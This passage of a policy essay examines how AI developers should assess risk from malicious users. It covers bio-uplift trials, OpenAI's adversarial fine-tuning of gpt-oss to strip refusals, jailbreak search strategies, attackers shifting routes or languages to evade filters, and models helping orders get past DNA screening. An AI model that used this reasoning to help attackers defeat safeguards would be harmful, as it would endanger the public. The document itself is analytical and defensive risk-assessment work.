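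Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with so few successes this estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks. This analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells better than text does.

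The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make novices many times more capable, but poor evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but with the rates they got, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against reading the result as a worst case. Newer models and more practised users might do better. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

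Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about a later model, Mythos 5, and a different kind of user. Its *System Card* (2026), published in June, states that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In one exercise on a beneficial plant-disease task, teams of general biologists did better overall than teams of specialists, which suggested to Anthropic that the model could substitute for specialist knowledge. Expert graders judged two days' work by a two-person team to be equivalent to 40 to 95 working days.

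Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, though it put the model near the border. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans it had already found flaws in. The company couldn't test the biological designs in a laboratory, so it doesn't know whether they would have worked. For known weapons, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. This is partly a precaution, since Anthropic now assumes a model has this ability unless it finds compelling evidence that it doesn't.

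Both findings can be true because Hong and colleagues counted novices who finished physical work, while Anthropic mostly had experts judge plans and predictions, and used a model released about a year later. Some of Anthropic's results support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Teams of non-experts reported that the model helped them least with obtaining materials and producing a weapon, and every team's plan had critical gaps. But a well-funded group may already have a laboratory and suppliers and lack only the expertise, so a safeguard in the model could matter more against that group than against a novice.

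### When anyone can download the model

The dispute sharpens when a developer releases a model's weights, because the developer can no longer watch for misuse, suspend accounts or improve its filters. It can ask websites to stop offering the weights, but it can't recall copies people already have.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if the main defences are outside the model, open and closed releases may not differ much in safety. An email filter, for example, stops a phishing message whichever model wrote it. They concede that monitoring is a notable advantage of closed models, and they want assessors to compare open and closed models separately for each kind of misuse.

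The comparison is different for the poisoner. His conversation with the chatbot may be the only warning before the crime, especially if he uses something from the kitchen cupboard. With an open model, no company sees that conversation.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Kapoor and colleagues found no established division of safety duties between the developers of open models and the businesses that use them. They ask developers to publish which precautions they have taken and which they expect of others, so that businesses don't assume the developer has already taken precautions that were left to them.

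### OpenAI plays the attacker

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Developers of earlier open models had often estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the published version, which a determined attacker will change.

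So the OpenAI researchers changed it themselves. They made a version that almost never refused, and tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They had in mind an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could modify such a model but couldn't build one from scratch. They then compared their versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open models from other developers.

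The modified gpt-oss generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. In biology it scored slightly higher overall than the other open models, though on most tests at least one of those models did about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

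The comparison has weaknesses, and only some favour OpenAI. The researchers didn't modify the rival models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because they had limited training data and used simple tools. They were also judging their own employer's product, although an outside organisation, SecureBio, helped with some of the biology tests.

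OpenAI justified the release largely by marginal risk, the method that people on this side of the argument recommend. To do so, it had to describe an attacker, imitate him and measure what he gained. A developer may leave much of the defence to email providers and DNA suppliers, but it can't claim that its model adds little to an attacker's abilities unless somebody has assessed the attacker.

### How small additions grow

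Wallace and colleagues warn about a weakness in their own method. If developers compare each open model only with the models already available, a series of small steps can lead to a dangerous model. For example, if each new model is 10% more useful to attackers than the best one before it, every developer can call its own addition small, yet after ten releases attackers have a tool about 2.6 times as useful as the one they started with. The researchers therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

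Small increases in risk also matter when many people use a model. Suppose a model raises a criminal's chance of success from 1% to 1.4%. If 10,000 people attempt the crime, 40 more of them succeed. None of them got much help, and each could probably have found it elsewhere with more effort. Laboratory trials measure the marginal risk for a single attacker, which has to be multiplied by the number of attackers to estimate harm to the public. Access to the model may also lead some people to try who would otherwise have given up.

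### What only the developer can do

Before a release, the developer is usually the only party that can delay it, limit it or warn others. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it at first gave access to only a few major technology companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing. This was meant to reduce the risks of broad access, and defenders could use the model to find faults in their software before attackers had anything similar. A hospital or a power company couldn't have arranged this for itself, because it wouldn't have known the model existed.

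Governments can intervene too, although they depend on developers to tell them what is coming. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted part of this reply. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written after Project Glasswing began, they say that evaluating models before release could give defenders more time, but they object to relying on it. They think open models follow the best closed ones within months, so restrictions give society a little time, which it has to use to strengthen its defences. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies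 of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand similarly. He says the agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep powerful hacking tools from people who would misuse them.

The 2024 essay had already proposed a purpose for developers' tests that fits this view. It argued that a test can't establish that nobody will misuse a model, but can warn defenders about what attackers will soon be able to do. It recommended that outsiders lead this work, because a developer that finds a serious danger it can't fix will have to admit to releasing a dangerous product, and so may prefer not to look. This is a good reason to have independent testers, but they still need the developer to give them the model in time.

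### Whether the others are ready

DNA suppliers may not screen their orders, even if they should. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have done too little to prepare, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. They blame a political system in which it is easier to restrict a few AI companies than to coordinate thousands of organisations. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert money and attention from those defences.

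Both concerns are reasonable, but a developer has to release its model into the world as it is now. The US nuclear regulator could name the agencies that would deal with a hijacked airliner, and had rehearsed with them. An AI developer that relies on DNA suppliers to screen orders would need to know how many of them do, and what happens when someone orders from one that doesn't.

The developer's product may also weaken the defence the developer relies on. Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone get a dangerous order past DNA suppliers' screening. It reported that Mythos 5 succeeded against at least one screening method for two of ten pathogens, which was below even the company's threshold for low concern. A supplier can't run that test on a model that only the developer has, so it depends on the developer to run the test and report the result.

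A further difficulty is that email providers, hospitals and schools pay heavily for stronger defences while the developer collects the subscription fees. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones, but saw no legal way to make developers pay. When the law holds a developer responsible for harm done by an attacker is a separate question.

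## Whether the risk from attackers can be estimated

A developer that assesses both the risk from the poisoner and the risk to the patient who gets wrong medical advice has to decide how much effort to put into each. Safety engineers usually decide this by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. If that also works for attackers, the developer can rank both risks on one list, as supporters of a joint assessment want. If it doesn't, the developer needs another way to decide when its protection is good enough, which strengthens the case for a separate security assessment and for a stated limit on the attacker's capability.

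### Two formulas

A safety engineer lists the events that could cause harm and numbers them from 1 to n. Each event i has a probability pᵢ and, under a given defence d, causes a loss Lᵢ(d). The expected loss is

E(d) = p₁L₁(d) + p₂L₂(d) + … + pₙLₙ(d)

and the engineer looks for the defence that makes E(d) smallest, or at least small enough to tolerate. Taking the probabilities from past records assumes a stable distribution, meaning that the same events will go on happening about as often as before. For motors this is usually reasonable, since a motor doesn't fail more often because somebody has studied it.

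A security engineer lists attacks, and assumes that the attacker will choose whichever does the most damage. The quantity to reduce is the worst loss:

W(d) = the largest of L₁(d), L₂(d), …, Lₙ(d)

Choosing the defence d with the smallest worst-case loss, W(d), is called a minimax strategy. It needs no probabilities, but someone must decide which attacks to list, because a strong enough attacker can always do terrible harm. The design basis threat for nuclear plants is one way to limit that list.

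Qi and colleagues find both the average-case and the minimax approach in machine learning. To train a chatbot to refuse, developers collect a large set of forbidden requests and adjust the model until it seldom answers them, which reduces the average loss over that set. Adversarial training is their standard example of the minimax approach. The developer searches for the inputs on which the current model performs worst, trains the model on those, and searches again.

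### One chance in a million

Suppose one input in a million gets past a chatbot's safeguard, and people's inputs are effectively random. A patient who asks one question a day would go about 2,700 years, on average, before seeing a failure, so a safety engineer can reasonably call such failures rare.

An attacker with software can try a million inputs. If a safeguard fails on one in a million random inputs, the probability that at least one of N random tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ. This is 63% for a million tries and 95% for three million, even though the safeguard's failure rate per input stays the same.

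Even these figures overstate the chatbot's security, because they assume that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. A player guessing a number between one and a million may need hundreds of thousands of guesses if told only "right" or "wrong", but at most 20 if told "higher" or "lower", because each guess then rules out half of the remaining numbers. A chatbot's refusals rarely give such clear hints, but any sign that one attempt came closer than another shortens the attacker's search.

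The one-in-a-million figure describes the inputs. To estimate the probability of harm from it, the developer also has to know who is choosing the inputs and what that person can learn.

### When the attacker changes route

Records of past attacks raise a different problem. Suppose attackers can reach a company by two routes, and an attack costs the company $100,000 by the first route and $60,000 by the second. In the past, 90% of attackers used the first route and 10% used the second, so the average attack cost $96,000. The company can afford to block only one of the routes.

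If the company blocks the first and attackers keep choosing as before, nine in ten attacks fail and the rest each cause a loss of 60, so the forecast loss is 0.1 × 60 = 6 per attack. If it blocks the second, the forecast is 0.9 × 100 = 90. The company therefore blocks the first, but the attackers notice and switch to the second. Every attack now causes a loss of 60, ten times the forecast.

The company still blocked the right route. A minimax strategy leads to the same choice, since blocking the second route instead would have left the company open to a loss of 100. Its mistake was to expect a remaining loss of 6 per attack when the loss would be 60. Suppose it could also block the second route for 20 per attack. It would refuse because it expects to avoid a loss of only 6, although it should pay because the loss avoided would be 60.

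Some attackers won't switch, perhaps because they know only one method. If half of those who used the first route switch and the rest give up, the loss is 33 per attack. The loss therefore lies between 6 and 60, and evidence about how readily attackers switch would narrow that range. A man with a grudge against one relative may give up after a refusal, but a criminal gang that makes its living from attacks probably won't.

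### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a national assessment of the risk of terrorist attacks using any of 28 biological agents, such as anthrax. Contractors built an event tree, a diagram that starts with a terrorist group's decision to attack and branches at each later step, including the choice of agent and target. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, and computer models estimated the resulting deaths. The method came from the study of accidents at nuclear plants. In slides that DHS later released, a contractor called the move from reactor accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward".

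A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, disagreed in 2008. It found mathematical errors and models that needed more data than anyone had. It mainly objected that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes. Terrorists watch what defenders do and adjust their plans. The committee concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input", and advised DHS to correct the faults before basing decisions on the assessment.

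Analysts can derive the probability of an attack by describing what the attacker wants, what he can do and what he can see, and then working out which attack suits him best. The committee offered three ways of doing this, including a three-stage model in which the government invests in defences, the terrorists see them and choose an attack, and the government responds with what it has bought.

Five of the committee's members explained the objection to a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined using the DHS method before September 11, 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to attackers choosing the World Trade Center as the target and another to their choosing airliners as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a very small risk, and officials would have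 dismissed it.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because any one detailed scenario should have a small probability, whether or not somebody intends it, and the risk is the sum over all the scenarios. If there are 10,000 possible plots, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of happening and killing 3,000 people, no single plot looks important, but together they account for 30 expected deaths a year. The example does show that it is dangerous to rank scenarios one at a time and ignore everything near the bottom.

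### How an estimate can defeat itself

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) made a stronger case, using small invented examples. Brown had served on the National Research Council's committee.

In one hypothetical case, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail, so he carries out the third. Whatever order the experts choose, the two attacks they thought most likely never happen. A different attacker, unsure which attack would work, copies the experts' first choice. Their prediction is then always right, but a random ranking would be just as accurate, because this attacker carries out whichever attack is ranked first.

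Secrecy prevents both of these problems, but it doesn't help in Brown and Cox's main example, where the attacker knows something the defender doesn't. An attacker can strike one of two ports, A or B. At first, everyone knows that an attack has a 30% chance of success at A and a 60% chance at B. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000.

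The attacker wants only to succeed, so he seems certain to choose B, and the defender should protect B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he attacks B. Otherwise he attacks A, with a 30% chance of success. Protecting B alone now saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both ports lightly saves 576,000. The defender had the correct probabilities for each port but made the worse decision by relying on them.

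Brown and Cox also give the attack probabilities for an attacker who can investigate both ports before choosing, and who prefers A if both attacks would work. The expected deaths in each case follow from their figures:

| What the attacker can find out | Protect A heavily | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
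| Whether each attack would work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can look for the worst figure in each column. Protecting B could leave 342,000 expected deaths, whereas protecting both leaves at most 144,000. Brown and Cox recommend choosing this way, which they call robust optimisation. The defender collects every set of attack probabilities consistent with what is known, and picks the defence whose expected loss is lowest under the least favourable set:

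choose d to minimise the largest value of E(d) over all plausible sets of probabilities

This combines the two earlier formulas. The defender still uses the known figures of 30% and 60%, but assumes the worst about what the attacker knows, since that is unknown. But if the attacker turns out to know no more than the defender, protecting both ports leads to 60,000 more deaths than protecting only B.

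The example doesn't support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both ports. They reason that he then won't attack if neither attack would work, which lowers the chance of any attack to 72%. But every attack he does launch succeeds, so with no defences at all he would kill 720,000 people on average, compared with 600,000 for an attacker who knew no more than the defender.

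### Misleading success rates

A long record of attacks can also mislead. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, a defender has data on more than 2,000 attacks of two types.

| | Success rate, type A | Success rate, type B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

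The defender sees only the first row, and strengthens the defences against type A. Yet type B works better for both groups of attacker. Type A has the higher overall rate only because the elite attackers have nearly always used it. If the new defences push them towards type B, they will succeed more often than before. (The 91% rests on 11 attacks, so a careful analyst would distrust it, but even half that rate would be four times what the defender expects.)

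A developer could make the same mistake with its own logs. Suppose most successful jailbreaks are in English because the most skilled attackers write in English. The developer strengthens its English filters, and those attackers switch to another language, where the filters may be worse than the developer inferred from the old figures.

### The defence of probability

DHS had asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to respond to the committee. In their reply, which DHS published with its own review, they accept that attack probabilities are by far the hardest part of the estimate. But they argue that experts can often judge which of two attacks is more likely even when they can't put an absolute figure on either. Many would agree, for example, that terrorists are more likely to use a radiological weapon than a nuclear bomb, because a radiological weapon is much easier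 to make.

To account for attackers adapting, they propose estimating the probabilities for today's defences and estimating them again whenever the defences change. Von Winterfeldt had done this in a study of whether to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles, in which he expected the protection to deter some terrorists. On this view, every probability, whether of an attack or an earthquake, depends on what the analyst knows at the time.

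Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven senior specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that probabilistic methods are useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on these methods alone and wanted to supplement them with others. The poll is good evidence that the methods had respectable support, but it is little evidence for or against the 2006 assessment, which the specialists didn't necessarily know.

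Both sides expect terrorists to react to defences, but they disagree about how much an analyst can know. Ezell argued in a later letter that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. They also questioned a US military system for predicting political crises, which Ezell had cited for its high standard of 80% accuracy. An evaluation of that system had found that a naive model could come close to the standard mainly by assuming that existing conditions would continue, an assumption that misses the start of every conflict.

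That seems a fair warning to an AI developer, because a forecast that next month's misuse will look like last month's will usually be accurate but will fail when somebody finds a new jailbreak.

But the committee's alternatives also require information that the analyst may lack. To calculate a terrorist's best attack, an analyst has to know what the terrorist wants and believes, which may be as hard as guessing what the terrorist will do. An error about the terrorist's aims can produce a precise but wrong answer. Robust optimisation is less vulnerable to this problem because the defender can include several possible aims, but the more it includes, the closer the result comes to a simple worst-case analysis.

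Probability estimates also work better for common attacks than for rare ones. Bioterrorism has been so rare that experts had little to go on except judgement. The operator of a popular chatbot, however, may see thousands of attempts at ordinary misuse every day, and can count them and see what happens after it changes a filter. The poisoner's attempt is ordinary misuse of this kind, so the developer can estimate how many people like him will try and how many will give up, provided that it keeps checking the figures and doesn't apply them to a group of expert attackers.

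### Two courts and a terrorist attack

American courts have considered a version of this question. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. When a California power company wanted to build a storage facility for spent nuclear fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant, a local group called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to include a terrorist attack in its study, but the Commission refused.

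Officials and government lawyers gave several reasons for this position, in the California case and in a later one from New Jersey. They said an attack is too remote from the decision to grant a licence. In the New Jersey case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called the terrorists a "superseding cause", a legal term for a later act that breaks the link between an earlier one and the harm. According to Courthouse News, the Commission also treated terrorism as a security matter that belongs outside a licensing review. In its Supreme Court brief in *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, the Justice Department raised the question of whether the Commission has to consider a risk that nobody can quantify well enough to inform its decision.

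In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the Commission. Judge Sidney Thomas, who wrote the opinion, dissented three years later in a case about hijacked aircraft. According to ELR's summary, *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Commission broke the law by categorically refusing to consider the effects of an attack. The subtitle of a note by the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), describes the risk as "not too speculative" for an environmental review.

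New Jersey then made the same argument, asking the Commission to study an attack from the air before it renewed the Oyster Creek plant's licence for 20 years. The state lost in the Third Circuit's *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). According to FindLaw's summary (2009), the court found no reasonably close causal relationship between renewing the licence and the effects of an attack. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) pointed out that the two appeals courts now disagreed, so the Commission's duty depended on where a plant was.

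The main disagreement was over causation. A developer could use the Third Circuit's reasoning to argue that the poisoner, not the release of the chatbot, causes the death. That argument might matter in a lawsuit, but it is a poor reason to leave the poisoner out of a risk assessment. The assessment is meant to find harms that the developer could prevent, and engineers routinely guard against events they wouldn't be blamed for.

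The Third Circuit's second ground is more useful to an engineer. Courthouse News reported that the Commission had already studied the effects of an attack in its general and plant-specific environmental statements, and that Judge Jane Roth found those effects would be no worse than a severe accident's. If that is right, the Commission can estimate the damage from an attack without knowing how likely one is, because the radioactivity spreads in the same way whoever released it. The comparison holds only if the accident study covers failures as bad as those an attacker could cause. Engineers may leave out the failure of three separate safety systems in the same hour because it is so unlikely to happen by chance, but a saboteur could cause it.

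Roth also found the risk of sabotage too small to justify a review, according to the same report. That finding is a rough estimate of probability, which is somewhat inconsistent with the government's suggestion in the California case that the risk might be impossible to quantify meaningfully. If people can reasonably judge a risk to be small without putting a figure on it, they can also judge it to be large enough to study.

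The later cases suggest that considering an attacker needn't be very demanding. After its defeat, the Commission wrote a supplementary assessment for the California site. The Mothers for Peace asked to examine sensitive security information in a closed hearing, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the same court held that the Navy had to address a possible terrorist attack when redeveloping a site in San Diego, and that it had done so adequately because it had considered the relevant factors and taken a "hard look". An agency can meet that test without calculating the probability of an attack, and an AI developer could do the same.

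### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A developer can test how well a safeguard works in two ways. In a fixed test, testers send a prepared list of harmful requests and known jailbreaks and count how many get through. In an adaptive test, people or programs study how the particular safeguard works, try to defeat it, and change their approach after each failure.

A fixed test takes few resources to run, and the developer can repeat it exactly after every change to the model. The results can also be analyzed with ordinary statistics. If a filter blocks all of 1,000 requests drawn at random from some source, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the requests from that source would get through. This is useful if the source is last month's customers, but it doesn't give the same assurance about an attacker, who will write a request unlike theirs.

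The same limitation affects training. Training a model to refuse testers' requests makes it less likely to give harmful answers to similar requests. If the developer then tests the model on similar requests, the result will overstate how well the safeguard works.

An adaptive test is closer to the minimax formula because the testers search for the worst loss, though they can never be sure they have found it. A successful attack proves that the worst loss is at least that bad. If the testers fail, their failure shows only what they couldn't do in the time they had. When a developer reports that nobody broke its safeguard, readers need to know who tried, for how long, and how much they knew about the safeguard.

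According to Qi and colleagues, security researchers tend to judge a defence as either secure or broken, and one successful adaptive attack is often enough to discredit it. They cite six papers from 2016 to 2022 as examples. This history is a good reason to distrust a defence that has passed only a fixed test. OpenAI's researchers reasoned the same way when they modified gpt-oss before its release.

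Still, describing a safeguard as "broken" leaves out how much effort it took to break. One safeguard may fail after a teenager spends five minutes rewording a request, and another after a team of specialists works on it for six weeks. The second would almost certainly have stopped the poisoner, unlike the first.

### Measuring the cost to the attacker

Because an attack can take five minutes or six weeks, a developer could measure the time, money or skill it requires instead of estimating its probability. The developer can then test a safeguard without guessing how many poisoners there are or what they are thinking.

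Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* rates weaknesses by the obstacles that remain for an attacker. Ladkin notes that an attacker's motive can change while the equipment stays the same. Engineers can't calculate, for instance, the probability that someone with access has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to do some damage.

Measuring the resources needed to defeat a safeguard has practical advantages over estimating a probability or giving a simple verdict. Two teams of similar skill should get roughly similar results, and the developer can repeat the test after a change to see whether the safeguard has improved. The developer can also compare the result with the classes of attacker in the RAND report on stolen weights, which are defined by people, time and money. If specialists defeat a safeguard in two days, the developer knows that it won't stop a criminal syndicate that has several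 months to work on it.

Risk is hard to estimate from the effort an attack takes, because the first attacker puts in most of that effort. Ladkin distinguishes between how hard an exploit is to devise and how hard it is to use, and he considers the second more important because people can sell an exploit or give it away once it exists. Suppose a specialist spends 200 hours finding a jailbreak and then posts it online, where a poisoner can copy it in a minute. If 1,000 people use it before the developer blocks it, the average effort per user, including the specialist's time, is about 13 minutes. So the developer has to measure the effort needed to discover an attack, the effort needed to repeat it, and how long a published attack keeps working.

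Tests also give only an upper limit on how long an attack takes. If a team succeeds in 200 hours, it has shown that similar attackers need no more than that, but a more skilled team or one with better software might need 20. A failed 200-hour attempt doesn't show that other attackers would need longer. The developer should therefore treat a measured time as an upper limit that may fall, and measure it again when attackers get better tools.

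A developer can't decide whether a risk is acceptable just from how much work an attack would take. To compare 200 hours of an attacker's work with a one-in-10,000 chance that a patient gets the wrong dose, someone has to judge how many people would spend 200 hours on a poisoning, which brings back the probability the developer was trying to avoid. But this judgement is easier than the original one, because the developer only has to estimate roughly how many people have both the motive and the patience, not predict which attack will come. For most crimes, that number falls as the work required rises.

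A developer could record severity in the same way for every harm and use separate columns for how the harm might come about. For accidents, it would record a probability. For common misuse, it would record a dated count from the service's logs, perhaps with low and high figures depending on how many users switch methods when a filter improves. For attacks by skilled and determined people, it would record the resources needed to find an attack and to repeat it, and note who ran the test. The developer couldn't add these columns up, so a manager would have to decide whether to prioritize an accident or an attack without a single score for comparing them.

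## When the law holds a developer responsible for an attacker's harm

Suppose the man follows the chatbot's advice, his relative dies, and he goes to prison. The relative's family could sue him, but he may have little money, so they sue the developer as well. The developer's lawyers will argue that the murderer caused the death. That argument doesn't settle what a risk assessment should cover, but managers pay attention to what courts and regulators can make the company pay for.

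### When a crime breaks the chain

In the United States, a family suing for negligence has to show that the developer owed the victim a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the death. The failure must have been a "substantial factor" in the death, which means it contributed more than trivially, even if other causes did too. If the poisoner would have found the same advice just as quickly in a library book, the chatbot probably wasn't a substantial factor.

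The death must also have been foreseeable. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that general kind. The developer needn't have predicted this particular man or poison.

The poisoner's crime is an "intervening cause", an event that comes after the defendant's conduct and helps to produce the injury. An intervening cause ends the defendant's liability only if it counts as a "superseding cause". Judges have often, but not always, treated deliberate crimes as superseding causes. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that many judges follow, makes an exception when the chance that somebody will commit the crime is one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a burglary doesn't excuse a night watchman who sleeps through it, because the risk of burglary is part of what makes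 sleeping on duty careless.

In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), a federal appeals court held an apartment owner liable for an intruder's attack on a tenant. When Sarah Kline moved into the Washington building in 1959, a doorman was on duty day and night. By 1966 the doorman was gone, the entrances were often unguarded, and crime in the building was rising. An intruder attacked and robbed her in a shared hallway, two months after a similar attack on another tenant. The court reasoned that the owner knew of the danger and that only the owner could secure the shared parts of the building.

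After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, its owner sued companies that made fertiliser products of the kind used in the bomb, arguing that the companies could have made the products harder to turn into explosives. In *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), the Third Circuit rejected the claim because the products became a bomb only after the terrorists had altered them and combined them with other materials, which the makers had no control over.

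A developer that runs its own chatbot resembles the apartment owner in some ways. It controls the service, it can see attacks as they happen, and nobody else can repair its filters. A developer that has released a model's weights is closer to the fertiliser makers, since it can't control what people do with their copies. Neither comparison is exact. Kline was the owner's tenant, while the poisoner's victim may never have dealt with the developer, so the family would first have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty to a stranger. But the terrorists had to process the fertiliser, whereas a chatbot's advice may be usable as soon as it appears.

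### No safeguards and defeated safeguards

Qi and colleagues think, with caveats, that an American court could hold a company liable if it releases a model with no safeguards and the model causes harm. They contrast this with a company that follows best practice, but whose users bypass its safeguards and put the model to harmful use. Here, Qi and colleagues think the users' attack may break the causal link between the company and the harm.

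Under the *Restatement*'s exception, the poisoner's crime wouldn't excuse the first company. Every developer knows that some users ask for help with crimes, and that risk is the main reason for having safeguards.

The second company may not need the argument about causation. If its safeguards were reasonable, it wasn't careless, and a negligence claim fails before the court considers the poisoner's part in the death. The argument matters more to a company whose safeguards were poor. Suppose a developer knows about a jailbreak that has been circulating for a month but hasn't blocked it, and the poisoner copies it from a forum. He has defeated a safeguard, but the safeguard was meant to stop people like him, so a court that followed the exception would probably let the family's claim go ahead.

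"The user broke our safeguards" should be a weak defence by itself. A court would want to know how much work the attack took, whether the developer knew about the weakness and how quickly it responded. A developer that has measured how long skilled testers need to defeat its filter would have evidence on the first point, though that evidence could count against it if the testers needed only five minutes.

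### The missing standard of care

To decide whether a safeguard was reasonable, a judge or jury needs something to compare it with. Qi and colleagues observed in 2024 that a developer can shift liability away from itself by pointing out that its industry has no settled best practice for resisting attacks on language models. They quote the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who found it "unclear what a reasonableness standard should or would look like" for the security of AI in operation.

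This would help a developer but wouldn't protect it from lawsuits, because American courts don't let an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The court held the tugs' owners liable even though most tug owners didn't supply radios, because radios were cheap and plainly useful. A family could similarly argue that a developer should have used a filter its rivals hadn't adopted. They would need expert witnesses to show that the filter existed, worked and was affordable, which is harder and more expensive than pointing to a published standard.

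Two American court decisions from 2025 bear on the question indirectly. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including negligence, so the company couldn't get the case dismissed by arguing that a chatbot's words can never make it liable. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial established what safeguards would have been reasonable. The case also involved no attacker, since the person harmed was the user.

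In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, decided in June 2025, the attackers were Mexican drug cartels. Mexico argued that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew sold to traffickers. The US Supreme Court unanimously found Mexico's allegations insufficient, because knowing that some customers will misuse a product is different from helping them do it. But a federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, so Mexico had to show that the makers had aided and abetted crimes. A family suing an AI developer for negligence would only have to show carelessness.

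Neither decision fills the gap that Qi and colleagues described. Legislation may do more, because it now requires large developers to publish what they do about certain attackers. A lawyer can compare the defendant's published practices with those of other companies and ask why the defendant did less.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to the state's civil code that prevents a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame another person, such as the user.

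### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) deals with attackers in three places, and each applies to different products or different attackers.

Article 9 requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines this as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't mention malice, but it can include a malicious user, because crime is human behaviour and much of it is foreseeable. However, product safety law has mostly used the phrase for careless or improvised use, so a company could argue for the narrower meaning.

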